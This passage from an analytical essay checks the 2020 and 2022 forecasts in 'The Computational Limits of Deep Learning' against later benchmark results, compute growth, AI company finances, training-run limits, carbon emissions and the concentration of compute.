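Besides ImageNet, the 2022 version set targets for three benchmarks. MS COCO tests whether a model can find the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. SQuAD 1.1 tests whether it can pick out the answer to a question from a passage, and CoNLL 2003 tests whether it can recognize names in news stories. The table gives the first target for each and the cost of training under the power law.

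| Benchmark | Best error, 2020 version | Best error, 2022 version | Target | Cost, 2020 version | Cost, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 9.0% | 5% | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ |
| MS COCO | 46.7% | 38.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10⁶ |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% | 9.4% | 2% | $10⁷ | $10¹² |
| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 2% | $10³⁵ | $10²² |

The forecasts for these other benchmarks were even less stable than the ImageNet forecast. Between the two versions, the projected cost of reaching the COCO target fell by a factor of a billion, while that of the SQuAD target rose by a factor of 100,000. Part of the SQuAD increase must come from a switch in scoring. The 2022 figure counts every answer that does not match the reference exactly as an error. The best exact-match score in the 2020 version was 89.9%, so its 4.6% error can only come from the more lenient F1 score, which gives partial credit.

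The IEEE Spectrum article had suggested that the ImageNet error rate would reach 5% in 2025 if the trend held. *How Big Trends in Computing are Shaping Science* (Gill, 2024) reports a talk in which Manso said that, if the trend continued, the rate should be roughly 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2029. He said the real limit was the ability to build more powerful computers. He also compared the emissions from training a model with a 3% error rate to New York City's emissions in a month. The Spectrum article had made that comparison for a model with a 5% error rate.

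Progress has been much slower than either trend. The best model in the 2022 version, Google's CoCa, had an ImageNet error of 9.0%. Chen, Liang and colleagues reached 8.9% in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Greenewald and his coauthors had checked the data in their 2020 preprint against Papers with Code, a site that kept leaderboards for thousands of benchmarks. When the site closed in July 2025, its best ImageNet entries still had errors of roughly 8 to 9%. To meet Manso's date of 2026, the field would have had to make more progress in a year than it had in the previous three.

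The COCO record also fell short of its target of 30% error. *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training* (Zong, Song and Liu, 2023) reached an average precision of 66.0, or 34% error. The 2022 forecast had put the cost of reaching 30% at about $1 million, so cost can hardly explain why nobody had reached it. The best published scores on SQuAD 1.1 and CoNLL 2003 appear to have changed little since 2022.

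Wrong labels account for much of the shortfall, so the missed targets support the thesis less than they appear to. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually report their scores. A model that identified every picture correctly would therefore have an error rate of around 6% and miss the 5% target. It could do better only by reproducing the labelers' mistakes. This is possible to some extent, because the training labels come from the same process, but it would not make the model better at recognizing objects.

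The paper's power law has no such floor, and even a 4% floor would change the forecast greatly. Going from 9% to 5% would then mean removing four fifths of the errors that a model can remove, instead of four ninths, and no amount of compute would reach the 1% target.

Studies that correct the labels find that models were closer to the targets than their official scores suggest. *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined the remaining mistakes of leading models on a subset of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture. The best models already scored above 97% there, and nearly half of the answers counted as mistakes were correct. After Rücker and Akbik (2023) corrected 7% of the CoNLL 2003 labels in *CleanCoNLL*, the best models reached an F1 score of 97.1%, or an error of 2.9%. In the 2022 forecast, reaching a 2% error on the original labels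 would have cost $10²². On SQuAD 1.1, human readers match the reference answer exactly only about 82% of the time, so a 2% error would require models to agree with the reference far more closely than people do.

Researchers also lost interest in these tests. The five benchmarks in Roodman's price study cover mathematics, science and games, and none is on the paper's list. Developers had enough compute for a serious attempt on ImageNet. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which comes to more than a thousandfold since the 2022 revision. The 5% target required a 567-fold increase, but the added compute went into generative language models, which the paper had left out of its data. Nobody appears to have trained an image classifier with the 10²⁶ FLOP that the 2022 forecast specified, so the forecast remains untested.

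## Did the cost of training become unsustainable?

Thompson and colleagues took their figure of tenfold yearly growth in compute from a 2018 OpenAI post, *AI and Compute*. In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez looked at 15 systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. Growth did not continue at that rate, and it may never have been quite that fast.

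### How fast has compute grown?

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled a much larger dataset, with training compute estimates for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They divided this history into three eras.

| Era | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
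| Deep learning | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models | late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

The last era began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, when large companies started training a few models with 10 to 100 times more compute than everyone else. The compute used by ordinary projects kept growing at its old rate, so the last two trends overlap.

This jump explains much of the difference from OpenAI's estimate. A single trend line from the ordinary systems of 2012 to the giant ones of 2017 is too steep because it includes a one-time jump. Starting the line after the jump makes it too shallow. Alex Lyzhov, for example, calculated in 2021 that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive model of 2017, and argued that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first picked out the large-scale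 models by intuition. There are so few models in that group that its slower growth may be noise.

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that reused OpenAI's title, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated when the 3.4-month doubling would become unaffordable. They priced compute at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On the trend, the largest model would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021, $13 billion (as much as the search for the Higgs boson) by May 2023, and more than the annual output of the US economy by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

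Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last. It would have reached about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times less, and lists it as the largest known training run. Larger ones may exist, since most leading developers no longer publish the details. But compute still grew about fivefold a year after 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Lohn and Musser's expectation that progress would depend more on algorithms and specialized applications than on scale has held up less well than their calculations. So has the later suggestion in CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* that demand for the largest models was slowing.

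Better chips accounted for only a small part of this growth. Performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.49 a year, so a fivefold annual increase in compute requires spending to more than triple each year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which would still push the cost of the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027.

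On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute. Thompson and colleagues gave figures in the IEEE Spectrum article that imply almost the same share for an earlier period. NASNet-A, an image classifier from 2018, used 1,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and better hardware contributed a factor of six. They were right that most of the growth would have to come from developers buying more computing power.

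### What did the forecast leave out?

Developers did pay for training on a scale that "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" treated as prohibitive. The paper forecast that a 5% error rate on ImageNet would require 10²⁶ FLOP. In February 2025, less than three years after the paper's 2022 revision, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that amount, although it was a general language model rather than an image classifier.

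The paper estimates what better models would cost but not what they could earn. In the Spectrum article, Thompson and colleagues cited GPT-3's cost of more than $4 million and an estimated $35 million for DeepMind's Go system as signs of strain. They also described a European supermarket chain that had dropped a deep-learning system for predicting purchases. The system was markedly better than its predecessor, but executives judged that it would cost too much to train and run. This is the only example that compares cost with benefit, since the $100 billion forecast covers only cost. A company has little to gain from cutting ImageNet errors from 9% to 5%, but it can sell a good language model to millions of customers for many tasks.

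The authors considered spreading the cost of training through meta-learning, which they described as training one system on varied data and then using it for many purposes. They thought this was far from working, because image classifiers did much worse when an object appeared in an unfamiliar pose. But a few months after the article, Lohn and Musser pointed out that GPT-3 had already learned to write passable computer code and simple music without its developers intending it to.

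The 2022 version also leaves out the cost of running a finished model, because Thompson and colleagues had no data on how much people would use one. They therefore treated their estimates as a lower bound on total costs. That is correct, but people's use of the model also brings in the revenue.

### Can the companies pay?

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company's finances had looked much worse in December 2025, when its optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion,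 according to reporting that Epoch AI cites.

OpenAI is further from breaking even. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

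The companies that build the data centers spend far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that spending keeps rising while compute gets cheaper because use grows faster than costs fall, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

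Only a small part of this money goes to the training runs that the paper tried to price. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs that produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve its users. Developing a model therefore costs many times more than the final run, and a company could afford a much larger final run if it expected one to pay off. OpenAI has sometimes chosen not to do this. It used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception.

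Investors and cloud companies have so far covered the gap between revenue and spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. But Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune's report on its third quarter, or about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. The company can afford these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, and Fortune reported that quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

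### Will developers run out of time or chips?

Part of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. There is a limit to this, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Suppose that the two together improve by a factor of g a year, and that a run has to finish on a fixed date. A run lasting L years then achieves an effective amount of compute proportional to

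L · g^(−L),

which is largest when L = 1/ln g. With algorithms improving 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times, g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though its 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth would then slow unless developers added chips faster.

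AI developers can still add more chips. Epoch measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI add up to about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide.

Even the 10²⁸ FLOP forecast in the 2020 paper is now within reach. The largest known data center, xAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. At this rate, Colossus 2 would take a little over six months to perform 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had access to an average of about a million H100-equivalents. At that price, the run would cost very roughly $13 billion, far below the $100 billion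 in the 2020 forecast and about a quarter of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

However, the present growth rate can't last much longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. AI capital spending in 2026 was already approaching 1% of world output and using up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

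Epoch therefore concludes that the growth of compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", meaning unless AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Thompson, Greenewald and their co-authors made much the same argument when the largest language model had used less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch does not expect progress to stop when compute growth slows, because even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and chips would keep improving.

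### How much carbon does training emit?

The paper's forecast of the carbon emissions needed to reach a 5% error rate on ImageNet was 10¹⁰ pounds in the 2020 version and 10⁸ pounds in the 2022 version. Published figures for language models are close to the 2022 forecast. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 (2024) reports 8,930 metric tons, or about 20 million pounds, for training the largest version, based on the emissions of the local power grids. (Meta counts its net emissions as zero because it buys enough renewable energy to match its use.) Epoch AI estimates that training that model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same rate, training with 10²⁶ FLOP would emit about 50 million pounds, half the rounded 2022 forecast, and training Grok 4 would emit about 260 million pounds, a fortieth of the 2020 forecast.

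David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, made the opposite forecast in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). They predicted that total emissions from training would fall by 2030 if the whole field used efficient models and chips in well-run data centers with clean electricity. Emissions per operation have fallen. Patterson's group had earlier estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 metric tons. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model emitted about one-seventh as much per operation but took about 120 times as much compute, so its total emissions were 16 times as high. For emissions to level off, efficiency would have to improve much faster or compute would have to grow much more slowly.

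A single training run is also a poor measure of the industry's emissions. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025. Running those data centers at full power on average US electricity would emit 10¹⁰ pounds of carbon dioxide in about nine months. The 2020 paper predicted the same emissions for training one image classifier, though OpenAI's data centers also do research and serve around a billion users.

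### Who can still afford to train a frontier model?

Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker (2025) argue in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that the warning still stands. They point out that demand for compute grows faster than performance, and that this brings unreasonable costs and a disproportionate effect on the environment. They dispute both that better performance simply follows from scale and that every interesting problem needs a large model. In their view, the pursuit of scale also draws effort away from fields such as health and education and leaves a few companies to decide how AI develops. Manso has also warned about concentration among a few firms.

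This version of the argument can hold even if the leaders never run out of money, because a cost that OpenAI can finance may still exclude every university and most companies. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Cottier and colleagues expected that if costs kept rising, only the best-funded organizations would be able to pay for frontier models.

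A developer that cannot afford to train the best model may still be able to train a good one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted that rising costs might produce an oligopoly at the frontier but that capabilities would spread quickly, because better algorithms and chips soon make it cheaper to match an existing model (CNAS, 2024). If developers use most of their compute to find out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can also avoid much of the expense.

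Revenue has sustained spending at the frontier and strengthened the leading companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the first Colossus data center and part of the second from xAI, a competitor that carried out the largest known training run.
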